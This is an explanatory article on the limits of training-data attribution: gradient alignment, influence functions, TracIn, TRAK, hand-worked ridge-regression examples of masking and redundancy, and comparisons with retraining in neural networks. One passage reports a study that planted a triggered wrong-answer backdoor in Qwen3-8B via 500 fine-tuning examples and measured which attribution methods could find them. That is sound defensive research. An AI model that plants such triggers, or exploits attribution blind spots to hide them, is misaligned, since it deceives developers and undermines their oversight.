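# Limits of training-data attribution: gradient alignment, shared features and causal effect

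## What an attribution score computes and what a causal claim requires

Training-data attribution aims to trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training examples. For a given output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question or a classifier's label for a photograph, an attribution method gives every training example an attribution score for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to choose what to train on next. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also mentions using them to credit and pay the people who own the data.

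The best-known scores are based on the influence function, which comes from robust statistics and dates from the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to the predictions of neural networks. They knew that the theory breaks down for such models but argued that the approximations were still informative.

Most attribution methods compute a score from the gradients of one finished model, or a handful, without removing any examples and retraining. Reading a high score causally, as is natural, means predicting that the behaviour would be weaker in a model trained without the example. Whether that prediction holds depends on what the calculation leaves out.

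### One training step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Large language models have billions of them. For a training example $z$, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts $z$; for a language model it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words that actually follow. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry being the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A step of gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

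$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Now take a behaviour and express it as a number $B(\theta)$, for instance the log-probability of "Warsaw" after a question about Poland's capital. If the step is short, $B$ changes by roughly its own gradient times the distance moved:

$$B(\theta') - B(\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla B(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) \;=\; -\eta\,\nabla B(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

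The neglected remainder is of order $\eta^2$. The dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, measures gradient alignment. Up to sign and scale, it compares the direction in which the example pushes the parameters with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. The sign depends on convention. Many papers let $B$ be the loss on a test question, so if the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ lowers that loss. Some methods use the cosine, which divides by the lengths of both gradients and so discards how strongly the example pushes the parameters.

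The formula describes a single step very well. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the actual change in loss, step by step, for 100 test images and a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978.

Their method, TracIn, extends the formula from a step to a run. In its ideal form it credits each example with the fall in test loss at every step that used it, and the credits of all examples then add up exactly to the total fall in loss over training. That would require replaying the run, so the practical version adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

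$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

Earlier methods defined influence through changes to the training set. TracIn, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time. Its scores describe one training run and need not predict the result of a different run. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model trains on one early and the other late. The early one gets most of the credit, because by the time the model reaches the second, the loss on that fact is already low and the gradient small. If the early document were deleted, the model would learn the fact from the late one. *f-INE* (2025) reports a case of this kind, in which the first example of a class received a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower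 one when shuffling put it later.

### Adding the curvature

An influence function asks about the end of training instead of a single step. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ training examples and suppose that training has found its minimum, $\theta^*$. Give example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ of $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

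$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ brings in the Hessian $H=\nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$, the table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the minimum:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

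The chain rule then gives the effect on the behaviour:

$$\frac{dB}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla B(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The two gradients are the same as before, with the inverse Hessian between them. Adding a second copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

What the correction does is easiest to see along the directions $u_k$ in which the loss has a definite curvature $\lambda_k$. There the formula becomes

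$$-\sum_k \frac{(u_k\cdot\nabla B)\,(u_k\cdot\nabla L(z))}{\lambda_k}.$$

Moving along a steep direction quickly raises the loss on the whole training set, so the new minimum shifts little that way, and agreement between the gradients adds little to the corrected score. Agreement along a flat direction adds much more. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature is the average of the squared inputs, so a feature that appears in most examples creates a steep direction, and the correction gives it less weight. Plain gradient alignment lacks this correction. It can give a high score to two texts that share only a question-and-answer layout, because the layout accounts for a large part of both gradients.

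Real neural networks do not meet the derivation's assumptions. Training usually stops short of a minimum, and the minimum may not be unique, in which case $H$ has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the standard fix, which replaces $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative curvatures and adds a constant, called the damping, to every curvature. This makes the matrix invertible but changes the quantity being computed. It now approximates the response of a model that fits the added example better while being penalized for moving away from its current parameters and outputs.

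$H$ is also very large, with as many rows as the model has parameters. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues scaled to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then uses data to re-estimate the curvature along each of the resulting directions. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses every gradient by random projection, treats the network around its trained parameters as if it were a linear model, and applies an established formula for logistic regression that estimates the effect of leaving one example out. It uses a handful of trained models instead of the thousands that earlier retraining-based methods needed.

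### A causal claim as a counterfactual question

To claim that an example caused a behaviour is to compare the model that exists with one that does not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, pin the comparison down with three choices: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. The influence of an example is then

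$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta^{\text{cf}}) - B(\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual model and the average runs over the randomness of training. A complete counterfactual question might be this: by how many percentage points would the rate of flattering replies to a fixed set of 200 prompts change, if the developers deleted these 500 dialogues and repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model with the same settings? Change the prompts, the number of dialogues or the stage of training that is repeated, and the answer may change too. The third choice needs particular care where a model's own behaviour determines what data it meets next. There, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues, altering one item alters the later data as well, and the target has to include that.

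The common methods fit the scheme as follows.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on a test query | Give the example extra weight | One gradient step from the finished model |
| Trajectory methods such as TracIn | Loss on a test query | Give the example extra weight | Step effects added up along the recorded run |
| Influence functions | Loss on a test query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimisation close to the finished model |
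| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour one can measure | Remove the example | Retraining |

Every row describes a legitimate counterfactual. Gradient alignment correctly estimates, to first order, what one more training step on an example would do to the finished model. It is a mistake to treat that estimate as an answer to the question in the bottom row, which is what people usually mean when they say an example is responsible for something. Approximation error is only part of the gap, since Li and colleagues found that exact answers to different questions can rank the same examples in almost unrelated orders.

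Top-ranked examples that look right are weak evidence, though they often persuade people. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, shows the top training images that several methods picked for a generated picture of skateboarding. All the methods returned skateboarding scenes, including image encoders that rank by visual resemblance and use no information about the generator. Those encoders did comparatively badly when the test was to remove the selected images.

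Some developers explicitly reject a causal reading of their attribution results. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, with a feature it calls training data attribution. For a passage of output, this feature retrieves the training passages whose representations are most similar. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the feature under the heading "Similarity not causation" and state that they claim no training influence, since that would mean approximating what retraining would do. Yet elsewhere they use causal language for the same feature, introducing it as answering which training examples are "most influential" before calling it a scalable proxy.

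### Five assumptions between the score and the effect

Reweighting means changing how much an example counts in training, and deletion is reweighting to zero. To get from a high score to the statement "reweighting this example changes the behaviour", one needs five assumptions:

1. *Proxy.* The number $B$ that the method differentiates rises and falls with the behaviour of interest.
2. *Small change.* A finite change in weight acts like an infinitesimal one, scaled up.
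3. *Local response.* The way the parameters respond near the finished model matches what retraining would produce.
4. *No compensation.* The other examples do not make up for the change.
5. *Above noise.* The effect is larger than the seed noise, that is, the differences between runs on identical data that come from initialisation, data order or sampling.

The proxy assumption is necessary because the behaviours people worry about, such as flattery or giving a wrong answer on cue, have no gradient. A method needs a differentiable stand-in, usually the loss on a reference answer, and that loss covers every word of the answer, including words unrelated to the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) criticises standard influence functions for this, finding them too dependent on the prompt's syntax, and proposes differentiating the activation of a concept inside the model instead.

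Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of proxy matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then tested how well several methods could find those 500, using average precision, where 1 is perfect and random picking got about 0.1. With the same data and model, TracIn scored 0.87 when the proxy was the model's raw score for the answer token, 0.48 when it was the loss over the whole response, and 0.10 when it was the loss over the explanation. When they removed the top tenth of the training data in the best ranking and retrained, the model gave the planted wrong answer about 5% of the time instead of 81%, practically the same as after removing exactly the planted examples. So attribution can find causes, at least where a distinct group of examples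 teaches a distinct behaviour. But a good proxy was not sufficient. Plain gradient similarity and TRAK scored only about 0.2 with the same answer-token proxy, and deleting the examples they selected left the planted behaviour nearly intact.

The small-change assumption seems harmless for one document among millions, because $1/N$ is tiny, but it becomes doubtful when a group is removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) observed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can move the optimum a long way, so a first-order estimate may be inaccurate. They added second-order terms, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. This creates a trade-off with the last assumption on the list. Deleting a single example keeps the linear approximation accurate but may have an effect too small to detect, while deleting enough examples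 to get a clear effect can make the approximation less accurate.

Theorists have worked most on the local-response assumption. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match retraining poorly, and they expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They check their estimates against the local response described above and leave open how well that response captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand. Gradient methods can avoid this weakness. A method called MAGIC differentiates a test loss backward through the entire training run, with respect to the weight of each example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the result predicts the effects of changing the training set almost perfectly. The method is limited by the computation it needs,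 which grows with the number of predictions to be scored. For models small enough to treat this way, the local-response assumption is almost unnecessary.

Gradient alignment depends entirely on the no-compensation assumption. Given the finished parameters, its formula includes only the example and the behaviour, with no term for the rest of the data. An influence function includes the other examples through $H$, but only in their response to a tiny change. Park and colleagues note that most methods score a group by adding up the scores of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to capture how far their effects on the target coincide, which the plain sum ignores. On six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected sum matched the results of retraining without the group substantially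 better than the plain sum did.

Finally, training is noisy, so two runs on the same data can yield different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that attribution should predict how the data shift the whole distribution of outputs over runs. They partly defend influence functions, deriving them within this framework without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Testing a causal claim therefore requires repeated runs. Garima and colleagues already had to lower learning rates and enlarge batches because their influence-function estimates, which target the tiny effect of leaving out one image, were so noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, matched the accuracy of a standard five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer retrainings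 by explicitly estimating the variance due to training noise.

### Confounding, redundancy and interference

Deleting a high-scoring example may have no effect because of either confounding or redundancy. In confounding, a feature that many examples share, such as format, fluency or topic, raises the score although the example doesn't produce the behaviour. In redundancy, the example does contribute to the behaviour, but so do others, so the behaviour remains when one is removed. Garima and colleagues criticise leave-one-out itself on this basis, because deleting one of several near copies will probably do nothing, "even though the copies together are indeed influential". Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires deleting the whole high-scoring group instead of a single example. The behaviour disappears if the group was redundant and remains if the score reflected a confound, although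 something else about the model may then change.

It is hard to tell by inspection whether a high-scoring training sentence affected the model's answer or only resembles the test item. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without all sentences of a given grammatical construction. They looked only at test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences mattered for those items. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction, whereas a simple keyword search found it every time. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best figure was 86%. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were related to the target, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Such a sentence may score high merely because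 it shares a verb and a structure with the test item, or it may provide real indirect evidence about how pronouns refer back. Telling these apart requires an intervention. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one by William Dai and co-workers, who deleted the most influential sentences that lacked the target construction. Accuracy fell more than after deleting an equal number of random sentences, so at least some of the related sentences had been contributing.

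"Confounding" has a narrower meaning in causal inference. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines it for training data. The treatment is whether an example was in the training set, and the outcome is some measurement on the resulting model. Each example has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them occurs. Confounding arises when a property of the example affects both its chance of being included and the outcome. For example, a test for memorisation might compare articles from before a model's cutoff date with articles from after it. The two sets differ in topic and style, so a difference in the measurement may have nothing to do with memorisation. Including examples at random removes this kind of confounding. An attribution score involves no assignment to treatment, because all the examples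 it is computed for were included. The looser usage of "confounding" keeps only the general pattern, in which a third property produces the appearance of an effect.

Randomisation does not remove interference, where the effect of one example depends on which others are present. Even and colleagues point out that interference is unavoidable when many examples go into one model, because every inclusion changes the model on which all the outcomes are measured. Redundancy is one form of interference, in which a second copy of a document adds little because the first is already there. Examples can also depend on each other. If one document gives a singer's stage name and another gives the birthplace of the person with that stage name, a model may need both to connect the singer with the birthplace, and deleting either would remove the full effect. Adding up leave-one-out effects would count that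 connection twice, but would miss the shared effect of two duplicates. An example therefore has no effect independent of the set around it. Leave-one-out measures its effect with everything else present, while an experiment that includes examples at random measures an average over many different sets.

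## A linear model worked by hand: how shared features mislead the score

A linear model with squared error is simple enough to retrain on paper, so one can set each attribution score beside the exact effect of deletion. The two models below use ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights. Training minimises

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

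This loss has a single minimum, so there is no seed noise. The behaviour is an output of the model, so it needs no proxy. Any error in the scores must therefore come from the other three assumptions: small change, local response and no compensation. $J$ sums the losses instead of averaging them, so deleting an example takes its weight from 1 to 0. Below, alignment is positive when training on the example strengthens the behaviour. The influence function divides this alignment by the curvature of $J$ to estimate how much the behaviour weakens when the example is deleted.

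### Ninety-nine copies of one example

Suppose the training set is 99 identical examples with input 1 and label 1, and the behaviour is the model's output for input 1, which equals its only parameter $\theta$. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives $99(\theta-1)+\theta=0$, so $\theta=0.99$. Each example has the gradient $\theta-1=-0.01$, and training on it raises the output, so its cosine with the query is 1. With one parameter, a cosine can only be 1 or −1. The curvature is $99+1=100$, so the influence function predicts that deleting one example lowers the output by $0.01/100=0.0001$. Retraining on the other 98 gives an output of $98/99$, which is lower by about 0.000101.

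The influence function is almost exact when one example is deleted. After $k$ deletions, the retrained output is $(99-k)/(100-k)$, a drop of $0.01k/(100-k)$, while the summed influence scores predict a drop of $0.0001k$.

| Copies deleted | Output after retraining | True fall | Summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9899 | 0.000101 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
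| 98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.0098 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Deleting all 99 copies lowers the output by a hundred times the predicted amount. Nearly all of the drop comes from deleting the last nine, because the model learns almost as much from nine copies as from 99. Adding up the exact leave-one-out effects would not correct the prediction, since 99 times 0.000101 is only about 0.01.

Now suppose the training set contains only one such example. Then $\theta=0.5$, the gradient is −0.5 and the curvature is 2. Deleting the example lowers the output by 0.5, but the influence function predicts a drop of 0.25. The cosine is again 1, the same as for the example whose removal changed the output by a ten-thousandth.

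Both errors have the same source. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for what happens to a regression coefficient when a set $S$ of examples is deleted. With the ridge penalty of 1 added to the denominator, it reads

$$\theta-\theta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i\,(y_i-\theta x_i)}{1+\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

The numerator is the push from the deleted examples, and the denominator is the curvature that remains without them. The influence function uses the correct numerator but divides by the curvature from before the deletion, which is 100 instead of 1 when all the copies are deleted and 2 instead of 1 when the lone example is deleted.

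Higher-order terms fix this only slowly. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression each higher order of approximation adds one more term of a power series. For the 99 copies, each term is 0.99 times the one before. A second-order estimate therefore raises the prediction only from 0.0099 to 0.0197, and it takes about 230 terms to reach nine-tenths of the true fall. The pairwise correction of Heo and colleagues adds nothing here, because it comes from the curvature of the behaviour, and this behaviour is linear in the parameter.

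### A common style and a rare piece of content

The second model has two weights, $s$ for style and $c$ for content. Of its 999 training examples, 998 carry only the style feature, half with label 0 and half with label 2. The remaining example carries only the content feature and has label 1. The behaviour is $B=3s+c$, so the query depends mostly on style.

We can solve for the two weights separately. For style, $499s+499(s-2)+s=0$ gives $s=998/999\approx0.999$. For content, $(c-1)+c=0$ gives $c=0.5$. The model can't fit the style examples however long it trains, because their labels conflict. Its best prediction is about 1 for all of them, so each one keeps a gradient of size about 1, and the factor of 3 in the behaviour multiplies that gradient.

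| Deleted example | Raw alignment | Influence estimate | True fall in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, label 2 | 3.003 | 0.00301 | 0.00301 |
| Style, label 0 | −2.997 | −0.00300 | −0.00300 |
| Content, label 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Raw alignment ranks all 499 style examples with label 2 above the content example, although deleting the content example has 166 times the effect of deleting one of them. Cosine similarity gives the same order, with 0.95 for those style examples and 0.32 for the content example. One more training step on a style example with label 2 would raise $B$ six times as much as a step on the content example at the same learning rate. But retraining without that style example barely changes the style weight, because the 997 other style examples still determine it.

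The influence function divides each score by the curvature in that example's direction, which is 999 for style and 2 for content. This ranks the examples correctly and estimates the effects of the style examples almost exactly. But its estimate for the content example is half the true effect, because that example supplied half of the curvature in its direction. Dividing by curvature therefore corrects the comparison between a common feature and a rare one, but not the estimate for an example whose feature few others share.

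It also doesn't repair the estimates for groups. Deleting all 499 style examples with label 2 takes the style weight to zero and lowers $B$ by 2.997, but the summed influence scores predict a drop of 1.5. The high raw scores of these examples do reflect a real effect, because together they support most of the behaviour, whose value is 3.497, though each is replaceable. Deleting all 998 style examples has the same effect on the style weight and $B$, but the summed scores predict a drop of only 0.003 because the scores for the two labels cancel.

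*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of cancellation. A group total near zero may mean that no member matters much, or that large contributions oppose each other. The paper proposes using half the variance of the members' scores to tell these cases apart. In its experiments on three models, groups with more variance tended to have larger errors, though the errors were measured against the local response around the finished model, not full retraining. Low variance does not guarantee accuracy. The 99 identical copies have identical scores, so their variance is zero, but their summed score is still wrong by a factor of 100.

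### Masking

In regression, statisticians call this problem masking. Peña and Yohai (1992), in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, explain that when several influential points affect the fitted line in the same way, deleting any one of them changes little. Their examples use Cook's distance, a standard measure of how far a model's fitted values move when points are deleted. In a dataset of international phone calls from Belgium, six outliers distort the line. Deleting any one of them gives a Cook's distance of at most 0.27, barely above the 0.22 for a point that is not an outlier, whereas deleting all six gives 6.74. In data on a star cluster with four giant stars, the largest value for a single star is 0.41, and deleting all four giants gives 41.44.

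Summed scores sometimes work despite masking. Tamara Broderick and co-workers, who search for influential sets by adding up influence scores, showed that dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households from a microcredit trial changed its result to a statistically significant one of the opposite sign. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) recounts this result but also reports realistic datasets, some with a single input variable, where summed scores missed a small set whose removal would have reversed the conclusion. Summing exact leave-one-out effects failed too. The only method that passed all the paper's tests was to delete the most influential point, refit the model, and repeat.

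Even this stepwise method can fail. Konrad and Kuschnig construct an example with five points, where the task is to find the three whose deletion changes the slope most. Point A has the largest effect by itself, so the stepwise method deletes it first and cannot put it back. The best choice is the three leftmost points. Each has a smaller effect than A by itself, but deleting all three flattens the line completely. Konrad and Kuschnig's own algorithm ranks points by each one's push on the coefficient plus a multiple of its curvature, adjusts the multiple, and repeats until the chosen set stops changing. They prove that it finds the best set for a single coefficient with fixed inputs, but no such formula exists for deep networks.

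The opposite interaction also occurs. In an example from Hu and colleagues, deleting the two points with the largest individual effects changes the prediction less than deleting just one of them.

### Rescaling each example

Correcting the error for the lone content example takes little computation. An example's leverage is how much the model's prediction for that example depends on its own label (Carnegie Mellon University, *Lecture 20*, 2015). In the models above, it equals the example's share of the curvature in its direction: 1/100 for each of the 99 copies, 1/999 for a style example and 1/2 for the content example. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) multiply each influence score by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the leverage. This raises the content example's score from 0.25 to 0.5, the true value. For squared error, the rescaled score is exact for the deletion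 of any one example.

They tested the method with logistic regression on image, email and sound data, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of the deletion, while the rescaled scores closely matched the results of retraining on nearly every dataset. This difference matters for finding poisoned data. They added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training set, then predicted how deleting it would change the model's output for that picture. The rescaled estimate was much more accurate than the ordinary one. A single odd image is like the content example in that few other training examples move the model in the same direction.

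A group's rescaled score is still the sum of its members' scores, so it cannot represent redundancy. For the 99 copies the sum is 0.01, while the true fall is 0.99. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem for groups assumes that different examples overlap little, as random data in many dimensions would be expected to, but identical copies overlap as much as two examples can. The theorem also limits the size of the group, and here the limit is 49, well below the 99 copies.

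The Newton step does handle groups. It recomputes the curvature without the deleted examples and then takes one optimisation step from the finished model. For squared error this gives the exact answer, which is 0.99 for the copies. It needs a new matrix inversion for every group, whereas an influence function reuses a single one. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the accuracy of the two methods in logistic regression with $n$ random Gaussian inputs of dimension $d$, when $k$ randomly chosen examples are deleted and both $k$ and $d$ are small compared with $\sqrt n$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error grows as $kd/n^2$, and the gap between the two methods grows as $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. With many more dimensions than deletions, the influence function's error is therefore larger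 by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$.

### When summed scores still rank groups well

A score can rank groups correctly even when it badly misestimates the size of their effects. In the table for the 99 copies, the true fall and the summed influence both increase with every deletion, so their rank correlation is perfect even where they differ a hundredfold.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, were surprised to find something similar in real data. On each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression model and built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose members shared a feature value, clustered together or all had a strong influence on the same test point. The rank correlation between summed influence and the actual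 effect of deletion was still between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predicted effects were usually too small. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.86 for naturally occurring groups, each consisting of the sentences one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset.

Their analysis also shows that this need not happen. For $k$ copies of one example, they derive a correction factor, which equals $100/(100-k)$ in the model above. The factor cannot exceed one plus the ratio of the largest curvature to the penalty, here $1+99/1=100$, and deleting all the copies reaches that limit. A stronger penalty lowers the limit, so with a penalty of 99 instead of 1, the summed scores would be too small by at most a factor of two. Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets where the predicted and actual effects of some groups had opposite signs, and left open why the predictions are so much better on real data.

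Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an explanation in their work on rescaling. If the correction factor is about the same for most examples, influence scores are too small by a common factor, so their order is preserved. The same condition applies to groups in the style-and-content model. The true effect is 1.998 times the summed score for the 499 style examples with label 2 and exactly 2 times the score for the content example, so the scores rank these two correctly. For all 998 style examples, the factor is 999. Their summed score of 0.003 is far below the content example's 0.25, yet deleting them has six times the effect of deleting the content example. Rubinstein and Hopkins also saw this kind of failure in real data when they separated pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The factor varied so much with how the deleted group was chosen that influence functions no longer ordered the groups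 correctly, but their rescaled scores remained accurate.

Random groups of equal size are the easy case, because each removes roughly the same share of every large cluster. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a common test of attribution methods, correlates summed scores with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. A method could do well on the LDS and still miss the effect of deleting an entire cluster, since a random subset will almost never leave one out completely. Hu and colleagues question additive measures such as the LDS.

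## Influence functions compared with retraining in neural networks

The loss in ridge regression has a single minimum, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. A neural network's loss has many minima, and where training ends depends on the initial parameters, the order of the data and the number of steps. Retraining without an example can therefore mean starting from scratch or continuing from the trained model, and the two can give different results. Researchers have compared influence functions with both.

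### From a close match to a poor one

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 55,000 training images. For one misclassified test digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores and retrained the model after deleting each one separately. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, as expected for a model whose loss has a single minimum.

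"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested influence estimates on a neural network with only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images because repeated retraining was expensive. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps. Each of the 100 highest-scoring images was deleted in turn, and the network was trained for another 30,000 steps from the weights it had already reached. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86. This test kept the network near its existing parameters, where a local approximation works best, so it did not show what a network that had never seen the image would do.

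In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) applied the same procedure to larger networks. They again continued training from the finished weights, for 6% of the original number of steps. Each figure below is the correlation between estimate and outcome over the 40 highest-scoring training images for one test image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

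| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network of Koh and Liang | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Influence estimates generally matched retraining less well in deeper networks, but the match also depended on the test image and dataset, and one test image per figure is weak evidence for a trend. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression, also mattered. On a dataset of iris flowers, Basu and colleagues used a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

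They also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. After deleting an image, they trained for two more passes through the data, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. They then trained the original model for two more passes without deleting anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Extra training could easily hide the effect of one missing image, so the low correlations may be due as much to unreliable retraining measurements as to inaccurate influence scores.

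### Five sources of the gap

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out where the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining arises. For each of 20 randomly chosen deletions, they trained a series of models, starting with fresh retraining and changing one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. They measured the effect of each change by the distance between the outputs of the models before and after it.

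The *warm-start gap* comes from continuing training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and which one training finds depends on where it starts.

The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which amounts to penalising the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones. True retraining has no such penalty.

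The *non-convergence gap* comes from stopping training before the minimum. Suppose training on the 99 identical examples of the previous section stops early, at an output of 0.9 instead of 0.99. If one copy is then deleted and training continues to the minimum, the output rises to 0.9899. The deletion lowers the output at the minimum by 0.0001, but the measured change is a rise of about 0.09, which comes almost entirely from the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the gap as a nuisance in the retraining test, not a fault of influence functions.

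The *linearisation error* comes from treating the response to a finite change as linear. The *solver error* comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, here with LiSSA, an iterative method that uses small random batches of data.

Continuing from the finished parameters $\theta^s$, penalising distance from them and removing the effect of extra training together define a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters that minimise

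$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\epsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term lowers the weight of example $z$, and $\epsilon=1/N$ corresponds to deleting it. The last term is the damping penalty. The first replaces the training loss with a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the finished model. Writing $y$ for the new output on an example, $y^s$ for the finished model's output and $t$ for the label, this Bregman divergence is

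$$D = L(y,t)-L(y^s,t)-\nabla_y L(y^s,t)\cdot(y-y^s).$$

For the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, it reduces to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which does not contain the label. The objective therefore keeps the model's outputs on the other examples close to its existing predictions instead of fitting them to the labels. The finished model already minimises this objective when $\epsilon=0$, so minimising it does not continue any unfinished training. The linear models of the previous section had reached their minimum, so the substitution makes no difference for them, and without damping the response equals exact retraining.

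In neural networks it changes a great deal. The table gives the average distance between outputs for each source. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the models have different kinds of output.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
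| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, newspaper text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

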